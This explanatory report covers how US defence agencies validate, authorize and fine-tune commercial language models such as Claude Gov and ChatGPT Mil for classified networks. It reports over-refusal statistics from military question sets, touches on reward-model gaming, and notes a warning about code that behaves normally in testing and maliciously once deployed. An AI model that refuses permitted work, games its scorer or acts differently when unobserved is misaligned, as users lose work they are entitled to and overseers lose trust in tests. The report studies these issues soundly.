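# Government Validation and Fine-Tuning of Commercial AI Models for Classified Use

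## Foundation models, weights and classified networks

Governments, above all the United States, now run commercially trained AI models on computer networks that hold classified information. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models mainly for ordinary customers. Defence and intelligence agencies then use them, often in altered versions, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Before and during that use, an agency may validate a model by gathering evidence that it is fit for a stated government use, and may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The agency did not make the model and cannot find out what it will do by inspecting it, so it matters a good deal how far validation and fine-tuning reduce the agency's need to trust the developer.

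### What weights are, and what else shapes an answer

In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho define foundation models as general-purpose AI models that are pretrained on large datasets and serve many applications. The foundation models relevant to this report are mostly large language models. These models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute, at each point, a probability for every token that might come next. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The developer chooses the order of the operations, called the architecture, and training sets the values of the weights.

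Write θ for the whole set of weights. In pretraining the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and measures a loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The developer adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, then repeats this many times. Anything the model learns about grammar or rocket fuel is spread across billions of weights rather than written as rules, and no known method can extract all of it. The weights are stored as an ordinary file. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

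Later tuning adjusts the finished weights further, using examples of good answers or scores for better and worse ones. It trains the model to answer a question instead of merely continuing the text, and to refuse certain requests.

When an operator places an instruction such as "summarise in five sentences" ahead of the user's question, the text that the model processes changes but θ does not. The same is true when a search tool adds documents. A safety filter is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. A missing answer may therefore result from the weights, an instruction or a filter, and the user often can't tell which.

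Asking a model a question changes its input and not θ, which also addresses the common worry that a model will learn secrets from people's questions. In May 2024 William Chappell, a Microsoft executive, described a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that Microsoft had installed for US intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the model was static, meaning it could read files without learning from them. Commercial models do not normally change their weights during a conversation either. But a vendor can keep conversations for a later round of training if it receives them.

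### From pretrained model to fielded system

Take an invented agency, the Office of Maritime Analysis, which wants a model to summarise intelligence reports on arms smuggling by sea.

The vendor begins with a pretrained model that has had no further tuning. If an analyst pasted in a report and typed "Summary:", the model might write a summary, or it might just as easily invent another page of the report, because pretraining only trains it to continue text plausibly.

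Tuning produces the commercial release, the version the vendor sells to ordinary customers. This version summarises well, but it may still refuse to summarise a report that describes how smugglers packed explosives, because the vendor designed its refusals and filters for the general public. The vendor's usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model, may also prohibit some of the Office's work.

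The vendor offers a government version that only government customers can buy. Anthropic's Claude Gov and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil are examples. The vendor may have changed the weights, the filters, the terms of use, or only the data centre. The Office needs to know which, because it can still learn a lot about the underlying model from tests of the commercial release if the weights are identical, but those tests describe a different model if the vendor has retrained them.

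Next, the Office might train the model in a government facility on 5,000 old reports that its analysts have already summarised. The locally tuned version follows the house style in formatting summaries and grading the reliability of sources. The Office is now also one of the model's developers, and the vendor has never tested the weights in use.

Analysts use the fielded system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, document search, tools and user controls. The parts around the model can matter more than the choice of model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from the military's unclassified AI portal, including access to the official's inbox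 and a way to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps). This is one person's estimate, and the models also differed, but the missing features the official listed are all part of the fielded system rather than the model's weights.

Real cases don't always include every step in this chain. Many agencies will never fine-tune a model locally, and a vendor can build a government version directly from the pretrained model instead of the commercial release.

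### Secrecy levels, Impact Levels and permission to operate

The United States sorts classified information into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. To read a file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. A document search tool can enforce these rules file by file, but a model's weights contain no such check. A locally tuned model may therefore give any user information it learned from a file that user could not have opened.

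IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes the three main US military networks, which carry different levels of information. NIPRNet carries unclassified material and connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information, and JWICS carries top secret material. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks.

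The US Department of Defense (DOD, or the Pentagon) rates cloud services on another scale, by Impact Level (IL). (Since 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War under an executive order, but an official change of name would take an act of Congress, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.) IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data. Clouds at this level are not air-gapped, and the DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) says they must connect through access points that the department controls or approves. IL6 is for classified information up to secret, according to the *DoD Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the department's security guide for cloud companies. The checklist that STIG Viewer (2024) reproduces requires a dedicated cloud for such information.

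"IL7" is less clearly defined. The official scale stops at 6, and the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, does not cover missions above secret. An earlier edition of the guide had a section on clouds above secret, but the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records its removal "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy". Press reports still disagree about the term. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that IL6 and IL7 both go only up to secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) treats IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The second reading fits the guides better, since IL6 already reaches secret and a higher level would otherwise have nothing to cover.

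Two officials have to sign authorizations before the Office can use its summariser on secret reports. DISA first examines the cloud service. For IL6, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, assessors start from the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's common security programme for clouds, and add the department's own controls. If the service passes, DISA's authorizing official grants a provisional authorization, which Rice (2018), in *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, describes as an acknowledgement of risk. The Office then assesses its own system inside that cloud, and an official of its parent organisation grants an authorization to operate. According to *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), the provisional authorization concerns the risk of the cloud service, while the authorization to operate concerns the risk to the mission.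 One provisional authorization can serve many agencies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises its own as a reusable certification that shortens each customer's assessment, though customers still have to carry out their own.

Neither signature certifies that the summaries are good. An official can properly accept the security risk of running a model that misreads one report in ten. Validation is meant to find those errors, and an agency that treats its authorization as proof of quality has confused authorization with validation.

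The term "secure enclave" has two meanings. Here it refers to an accredited computing environment for classified work, with a guarded building, vetted staff and a separate network. This environment depends on trusting its host, which is why the host needs clearances and inspections. Chip makers use the same term for a protected area of a processor that keeps data unreadable even to whoever administers the machine. An agency could use both at once, but a chip with a protected area does not make a facility suitable for classified work.

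### Who does what, and what the air gap changes

Usually a vendor trains the model, a cloud company or contractor hosts it, and the agency uses it. In the partnership that Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024, for example, Anthropic supplied its Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Palantir, a defence software contractor, offered them inside its own AI platform, in an environment with IL6 accreditation, and AWS provided the cloud. A defence analyst who used Claude this way was using Palantir's software on AWS servers, and Anthropic might have had no part in the exchange beyond having trained the model.

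An ordinary customer's question travels over the internet to computers that the vendor runs or rents. The vendor can log it, look for misuse, and tighten a filter or replace the weights within a day. The vendor can do none of this across an air gap, because the classified network has no connection to the vendor's computers. The vendor learns how its model behaves only from what the agency or the host chooses to report. To update the model, someone has to bring the new file in through a controlled transfer, and someone with authority has to agree to install it.

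The air gap does not protect against anything already in the weights when they arrived, and testing outside it cannot rule out a problem. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* reports that tools are often tested on NIPRNet before they move to classified networks. In the article, Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warns that code could run normally on NIPRNet and do something malicious on SIPRNet.

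Isolation also delays repairs. Suppose the vendor discovers that its model drops the word "not" from long sentences. Commercial customers may have the fix within days. The Office's analysts will keep reading summaries from the faulty model until the Office has heard about the fix, obtained the new file, scanned it, moved it to the classified network, tested the model again on its own reports, retrained its local version from the new weights and had the change approved.

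Approval can be slow even where there is no air gap. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear in early July on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI portal (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It appeared on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) called months of security testing. This was a first approval, not a repair, so it gives only a rough idea of how long a fix would take.

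### How commercial models reached US classified networks

Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 went live at the start of May 2024, after 18 months of work. Microsoft claimed that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. The service was not yet cleared for use, as Manson reported that it still had to go through testing and accreditation by the intelligence agencies. According to Harris and Cho, Anthropic stated in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier (most advanced) models on classified government networks. Its partnership with Palantir and AWS followed in November. Both companies' claims can be true, since Microsoft was hosting a model from OpenAI's line and Anthropic was describing its own models, but both claims come from vendors.

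In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December the department opened GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5 (IL5), with Google's Gemini as the first model.

In February 2026 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told company executives that he wanted models at every classification level, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which draws on Reuters. Anthropic's Claude was then the only model from a leading company on classified networks, where it was available through third parties, though this presumably excludes Microsoft's service for the intelligence agencies. Later that month the department moved to bar Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over limits on military use.

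On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to bring other companies' AI onto IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". Reports differ on how many companies signed, mostly because reporters filed at different times. The morning's press release listed seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Breaking Defense reports that Michael's office posted hours later that Oracle had joined, and Oracle (2026) issued its own release the same day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight, which is the correct number. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) counts Google separately because news of its deal had come out earlier that week. Several of the eight companies chiefly supply chips or clouds rather than competing models. The list names SpaceX, while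 Harris and Cho name xAI, the maker of Grok.

The announcement did not itself make the eight companies' products available to analysts. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) could not establish whether all of them were already authorized for classified networks, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found no date for when the models would become available.

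Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, as Vincent reported, and that users of Maven, Palantir's software for the military, were working with ChatGPT and Grok. He expected the rest to move by the end of the month. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court left the bar on Anthropic in place on 25 September.

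## How a government version differs from the commercial release

An agency cannot tell from a name like Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil which layer of the commercial product the company changed, so a workable definition of a government version has to include that information.

### The layers that can differ

Suppose the commercial release refuses to summarise the Office of Maritime Analysis's report on how smugglers packed explosives. The vendor could train the model further on examples of such summaries. This changes the model's weights, so any answer may change, even on subjects the new examples don't cover. The vendor could instead leave the weights alone and rewrite the standing instructions that precede each question to state that the users are cleared analysts. If a safety filter caused the refusal, the vendor could loosen it or switch it off.

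Other changes leave the software as it was. The vendor could relax its usage policy, promise in its data terms not to keep the Office's questions or train later models on them, or host the model on computers that fewer people can access.

A government version is one that the vendor offers only to government customers and that differs from the commercial release in its weights, standing instructions, filters, usage policy, data terms or hosting. The answers an analyst reads depend on the first three, and on any documents and tools that feed the model, but not on the usage policy, data terms or hosting. Tests of the commercial release therefore predict the government version's answers only if the weights, standing instructions and filters all match. If a host compresses the weights to fit smaller machines, that counts as a change to the weights, even if everyone involved calls it a hosting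 decision.

Refusals are not among the six because a refusal is a behaviour that can have several causes. A vendor that advertises fewer refusals has described a result without saying what it changed. Refusals still deserve their own line in any comparison because analysts notice them first.

### What the vendors have disclosed

Claude Gov is the clearest case of changed weights. In June 2025 Anthropic announced custom models for US national security customers working in classified environments, and said that agencies were already using them. It claimed that the models better understood intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and important languages and dialects, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Looser filters and new instructions could explain fewer refusals, but they could hardly teach a model a dialect, so the announcement already suggested retraining.

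Anthropic was more explicit in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March in its lawsuit over the supply chain designation. It mentioned a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". The sentence does not name Claude Gov, but no other product in the filing fits the description. Elsewhere in the complaint, Anthropic wrote that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic was arguing to the court that it had gone out of its way to accommodate the military, so it had a reason to stress how much less the model refuses, but little reason to invent the fine-tuning.

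Anthropic has not said which Claude model it started from to make Claude Gov, how it trained the new model, how far refusals fell, or whether it also changed the filters. It says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but that statement doesn't include the results. Outsiders can't easily check, because only people in classified environments have access. The Department of Defense has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

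There is much less evidence for the three assistants on GenAI.mil, all at IL5. Gemini was there first, and Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil joined it on the same day. Neither the vendors nor the department has publicly said that any of the three has different weights from its commercial counterpart.

The best available evidence that ChatGPT Mil uses the same weights as the commercial release is its model names, but this evidence is weak because a vendor can tune a model and keep the name. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff were using GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra, which are both names of commercial models. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) had also reported that federal staff could already use ChatGPT 5.4 through Amazon's government cloud.

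A defence official told Tucker that ChatGPT Mil is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". The official was explaining why sensitive information needs a separate environment, so the statement is about hosting, though it could be read to mean that the model itself is different. A former official told Tucker that the preparation involves finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and compiling the data that the model will use, none of which requires new weights.

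OpenAI's own description is no more specific. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised a "custom version of ChatGPT" with safeguards at both the model and platform levels. OpenAI also trains the commercial release to refuse some requests, so the mention of model-level safeguards doesn't establish a difference. The data terms are clearer. Information stays in the government environment, and OpenAI does not train its public or commercial models on it. In its launch release, the Department of War promised "a familiar commercial experience" and listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Vincent's source also mentioned an offline search function with citations. These features are all part of the fielded system around the model.

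It is even less clear how Grok for Government differs from the commercial release. Vincent described it as a Grok model "tailored for federal use", and spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond to questions. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists the features the department announced as a choice of reasoning modes, customizable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". Any of these could be added without changing the commercial model's weights.

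For Gemini for Government, the Department of War likewise advertised document retrieval and a connection to Google Search, both additions around the model. Tucker reports that the portal's versions of Gemini and ChatGPT have extra security functions but doesn't say what they are. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, wrote of the department's "special version" of Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, wrote of "military versions" of ChatGPT and Grok, but neither specified which layer was different.

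The same companies may supply something different for classified work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini in classified settings for "all lawful use", which Axios confirmed with a source in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract reportedly requires Google to help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", in wording quoted by 9to5Google. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, gave a similar account in a public post reproduced by Fortune (2026). This requirement doesn't show that the government has requested any changes, and "safety settings" could mean the filters alone or something trained into the model.

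OpenAI took the opposite position on classified work, saying in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it keeps full discretion over its safety measures and will not supply models without safety training. It added that other labs had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending its contract against criticism and did not name the labs in that sentence, but Anthropic's statement that Claude Gov refuses less fits part of the description.

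| Layer | Claude Gov | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government | Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuned, according to Anthropic; base model and method not disclosed | Not disclosed; commercial model names, according to Vincent's source | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Refusals | Fewer, according to Anthropic; amount not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
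| Safety filters | Not disclosed | Safeguards at platform level; difference from commercial release not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Standing instructions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Usage policy | Commercial policy with a government addendum | "All lawful uses", according to OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the portal; "all lawful use" for the classified contract |
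| Hosting and data terms | Classified environments only | IL5; data stays in the government environment and does not train OpenAI's models | IL5 | IL5 |

By asking the seller, an agency can learn more about a model than the public can. Under M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, a seller that did not develop the model may have to disclose the controls it has added. The memorandum's examples are classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters, which together cover θ, s and f. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since issued contract templates to enforce the rules. However, the rules are meant to ensure political neutrality, and the memorandum does not bind national security systems; it only encourages agencies to apply the rules to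 them where practicable. A classified user may therefore have to negotiate for information that a civilian agency can routinely demand.

### Why commercial models refuse government work

A developer that sells to the public can't see who is using its model, so it has to choose one answer for a bomb disposal technician and a bomber who ask the same question. It usually trains the model to refuse questions on dangerous subjects, which may be sensible for the general public but fails the technician. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), a paper on a language model for military use, attributes refusals to requests that a model can interpret as harmful, and acknowledges that this interpretation could be right for everyday consumer tasks. Military work involves many such requests, since soldiers handle weapons and have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

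The most direct measurements come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models and so benefits from showing that commercial ones refuse too many requests. They asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write realistic and common questions that an AI model might classify as unsafe. The veterans wrote 221 questions without AI assistance.

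The researchers put these questions to 31 public models and three military ones. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model judged whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank responses separately because a blank probably means that a filter outside the model blocked the exchange. The table gives selected results as percentages of responses. It omits the cases of missing information, so rows may add up to slightly less than 100.

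| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
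| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal rates vary enormously between vendors, and an agency that chose GPT 5.2 for this kind of question would have got almost nothing from it. The two Grok rows show that the same named model refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering, so the choice of mode in Grok for Government could matter a great deal to the user if the product behaves like the commercial version.

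EdgeRunner 20B is a version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned for military work, but it refuses requests at practically the same rate as the original. A vendor's statement that it has tailored a model for defence is therefore no evidence that the model refuses less.

The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so a logistics officer filling in forms would see far fewer refusals than these percentages suggest. The rates also depend on the wording. When other AI models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, GPT 5.2's refusal rate fell from 95.2% to 80.5% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 54.6% to 33.0%, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The scoring may also understate some models' refusal rates, because it counts an evasive reply as an answer if the reply contains none of the listed phrases. The researchers tested the public models largely through commercial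 services, so the results don't directly measure how Claude Gov or ChatGPT Mil behaves, and ChatGPT Mil also runs a later model than GPT 5.2.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *ARMOR 2025*. They used AI models to help write 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. One asks what limits an attack on a target when 15 civilians are likely to die. None of the 21 models refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The researchers had reviewed the questions to keep out violent content so that oversensitive filters would not distort the results. Even so, a few models refused questions over terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", and one refused questions on neutrality.

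The two studies are compatible, since models will readily recite the rules for using force, while many will refuse practical questions about weapons or terrorism. The Office's smuggling reports fall between these two kinds of request, so it couldn't predict from either figure how a model would handle them. It would have to test the model on a few hundred of its own reports.

Both research teams go too far in counting every refusal as a failure. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate query, but the model can't verify that a query is legitimate. Logging in to a classified network shows that a user has a clearance, not that they have a need-to-know or a lawful purpose. Whether an agency can safely give up the model's caution depends on how well supervisors and access controls check for both.

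### A refusal in the model and a clause in the contract

Anthropic's standard usage policy does not allow civilian customers to analyse foreign intelligence, but its government addendum allows agencies to do so if they collected the information lawfully. Signing the addendum changes only which uses are permitted.

Anthropic changed both the model and the terms, and the Office would need both changes to analyse messages it had intercepted between smugglers abroad. If it signs the addendum but runs the commercial release, the model may still refuse to do the analysis that the terms permit. Claude Gov may analyse the messages very well, but the Office would break its contract by using it this way under the standard policy.

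A clause can draw distinctions that training can't reliably teach a model. The text of an intercepted message doesn't show whether the agency collected it lawfully, so the agency's lawyers can enforce the condition in Anthropic's addendum, but a model can't do so by reading the message. A clause works only if people follow it and someone notices when they don't. Anthropic told the court that its usage policy gives it no special ability to control or oversee government operations.

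OpenAI argues that this makes usage policies a poor main safeguard, and that filters run by the vendor protect better against unacceptable use. Filters screen every exchange, but they lack context, as the model does. Under OpenAI's own agreement, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". Intent is no easier to infer from a prompt than the lawfulness of collection, so OpenAI needs the clause as well as the filter.

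The Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over the terms of the contract. The department wanted it to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dropping those bans would not have changed how the model behaved. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but did not say whether Claude Gov would refuse to take part in it.

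### Hard cases

If a vendor supplies the commercial weights with every filter off, the result is a government version because the filters have changed, but the agency can still rely on tests of the bare commercial model. FitzGerald and colleagues' results show roughly how much difference this could make. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% of the veterans' questions and returned a blank for 12.8%. If filters caused all the blanks, removing them would raise the answer rate to between 46.6% and 59.4%, depending on how the model handled the questions the filters had blocked. The model would still refuse the 33.5% that it refused outright. Removing the filters would probably have no effect on GPT 5.2, which returned no blanks.

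An agency might instead buy the commercial release under a contract for "any lawful use" and change nothing else. This also counts as a government version, though the model would give the same answers as before. According to Anthropic's complaint, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that all the department's contracts for AI services include such language within 180 days. If officials carry out the order, every AI service the department buys will count as a government version because of its contract. That is a good reason to name the layer whenever the term is used. An analyst who hears that the department has obtained Gemini for all lawful uses may expect a model that no longer refuses requests, but the clause alone doesn't change how the model responds.

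The riskiest case is when the vendor retrains the weights but leaves the terms unchanged. A contracting officer comparing the old and new agreements would find no difference, and the product might keep its name, so the agency could keep relying on tests of the old weights. An agency can protect itself by requiring notice of any change to the weights and checking that the file it runs is the one it tested.

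A delay in updates causes similar confusion, even without special tuning. At its launch, ChatGPT Mil ran GPT-5.4 Terra, while OpenAI's newest model in that line was GPT-5.6 Terra. A user who compared the portal with an up-to-date commercial account might have concluded that OpenAI had weakened the military's version, when the portal was only one model behind. The portal should be compared with the commercial release of whichever model it is running.

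## Methods of adapting a model to government work

Vendors that retrain models for government customers and agencies that train models in their own facilities choose from the same few methods. These differ mainly in the material the model learns from, which limits what each method can change. An agency can also leave the weights unchanged and use a search tool to supply relevant documents with each question, which is often the better choice.

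### Training on texts, examples and preferences

In continued pretraining, the agency trains the model on new text, such as field manuals, using the same loss as in the original pretraining. This can teach the model military vocabulary and background facts. It doesn't teach the model to follow instructions, because manuals contain few questions with answers, so developers usually do continued pretraining before the other steps.

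Training on the new text can also make the model forget what it already knew. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) used about 107 million tokens of public US military text, plus 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to limit this forgetting. The work came from two Korean universities and Hanwha Systems, a defence company that paid for most of the project. The Office of Maritime Analysis has much less text. If its 5,000 old reports average 1,300 tokens each, they total 6.5 million tokens, probably too few for continued pretraining to achieve much.

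The Office's reports are better suited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains on pairs of a request and a good answer. Write x for the request, including the report to be summarised, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the analyst's summary. The loss for one pair is:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

For each token in the analyst's summary, the model assigns a probability based on the report and the summary so far. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss over all the report-summary pairs. The loss includes only the summary's tokens, not the report's.

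This loss rewards imitation, so supervised fine-tuning works well for teaching formats and house style. But the loss doesn't measure whether the output is true. Suppose the Office's analysts often added a ship's owner from memory when the report didn't name one. Training on their summaries would teach the model to add owners too, and it may have to invent them.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. For any answer y, let Δ(y) = log p_θ(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x), which measures how much more probable the answer has become since tuning began. The loss for a pair is:

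L_DPO(θ) = −log σ(β[Δ(better) − Δ(worse)])

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Preference tuning suits qualities that analysts can recognise more easily than describe, such as appropriate caution about a weak source.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scorer grades them. The scorer may be a program that checks the result or a second model trained on people's rankings. Training adjusts the model to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. The agency doesn't need an example answer for every request, but it needs a reliable scorer, because training will reinforce whatever scores well. If analysts tend to rank long, confident answers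 highly, the model will learn to give long-winded, confident answers.

Brandon Stackpole, an Army programme manager, describes a sequence of these methods in *Building a Specialized GPT*, an opinion piece for the defence communications association AFCEA. Under his plan, an agency first trains the model on unclassified military material, then on classified libraries inside an air-gapped system. Analysts with security clearances then correct and rank its answers. Stackpole gives no test results, so the piece does not show how well the plan works.

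Park and colleagues measured the contribution of each step. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, which correctly answered 72.0% of their multiple-choice questions on defence. Continued pretraining alone raised this to 78.5%, and supervised fine-tuning alone to 80.3%. Doing both gave 85.1%, and adding direct preference optimization (DPO) gave 86.0%. Fine-tuning and DPO without continued pretraining gave 84.6%. An agency short of time could therefore reasonably skip continued pretraining, at least if it can turn its manuals into questions and answers, as Park and colleagues partly did for the fine-tuning step.

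### Low-rank adapters

Each of these methods can adjust all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Large language models store most of their weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67,108,864 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change every one.

A low-rank adapter freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. The adapted model uses:

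W′ = W + BA

The two thin matrices, A and B, together hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.39% as many as W. When 8,192 numbers arrive from the previous layer, A condenses them to 16, B expands them back to 8,192, and the model adds the result to W's output. B normally starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Sixteen channels are usually enough for a change of style or format, but may be too few for a large body of new facts.

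Adapters take up far less storage than fully tuned copies of a model. At two bytes per number, W takes up 134 megabytes and its adapter about half a megabyte. Ten fully tuned copies of a 70-billion-weight model would need 1,400 gigabytes. If adapters took up the same 0.39% across the whole model, ten of them would need about 5.5 gigabytes, plus 140 for the shared base model.

Training needs less memory too, because the computer tracks adjustments to far fewer numbers. QLoRA, which combines adapters with a compressed copy of the frozen weights, can tune 70-billion-weight models on consumer graphics chips, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024).

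The Office could keep one base model in memory and switch adapters between requests, with one trained on smuggling reports and another on fisheries reports. Because tuned weights can store secrets, it could also give each adapter its own access rules. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. However, an adapter works only with the base model it was trained with, so a new base model needs a new adapter.

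Adapters also make it easier to establish what changed in the weights. If an inspector confirms that the base file is identical to the one the vendor delivered, every local change must be in the small adapter file. But multiplying B by A gives the full grid of 67 million numbers that the Office added to the weights, nearly all of which may differ from zero, and the inspector can't tell from them whether the model will now misread a report. If someone merges the adapter into W and keeps only the result, the inspector will need the original weights to separate the two.

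The published military results don't establish how well adapters would work for an agency. Ruiz and Sell trained all the weights of their models, as did Park and colleagues, and EdgeRunner AI describes its runs as full fine-tuning.

### Tuning or document search

Document search, often called retrieval-augmented generation, does not change the model's weights, so the model can use a report the same day the agency adds it. To withdraw a report, the agency deletes it from the search index, and the model stops receiving it. Removing a report from a tuned model would mean training the model again without it.

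Search is better than tuning when the facts change often, when analysts need to see the source, or when users have different access rights. For example, training a model on last year's reports won't help it answer who owned a ship last week. Tuning is better when the agency wants a lasting change in how the model works, such as a consistent format, the correct reading of jargon, or a routine judgement that analysts can demonstrate but can't easily write down as a rule. The agency should also have enough good examples and a task that will stay stable long enough to justify the training. Before tuning, it should try a clear instruction with three or four sample answers, which takes almost no time or money.

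The Office will probably want both fine-tuning and search. It could tune a model to grade sources on its own scale and use search to find the reports. Each method can also help offset the other's weaknesses, since search may retrieve the wrong passage, and a model that doesn't know the jargon may misread what search finds.

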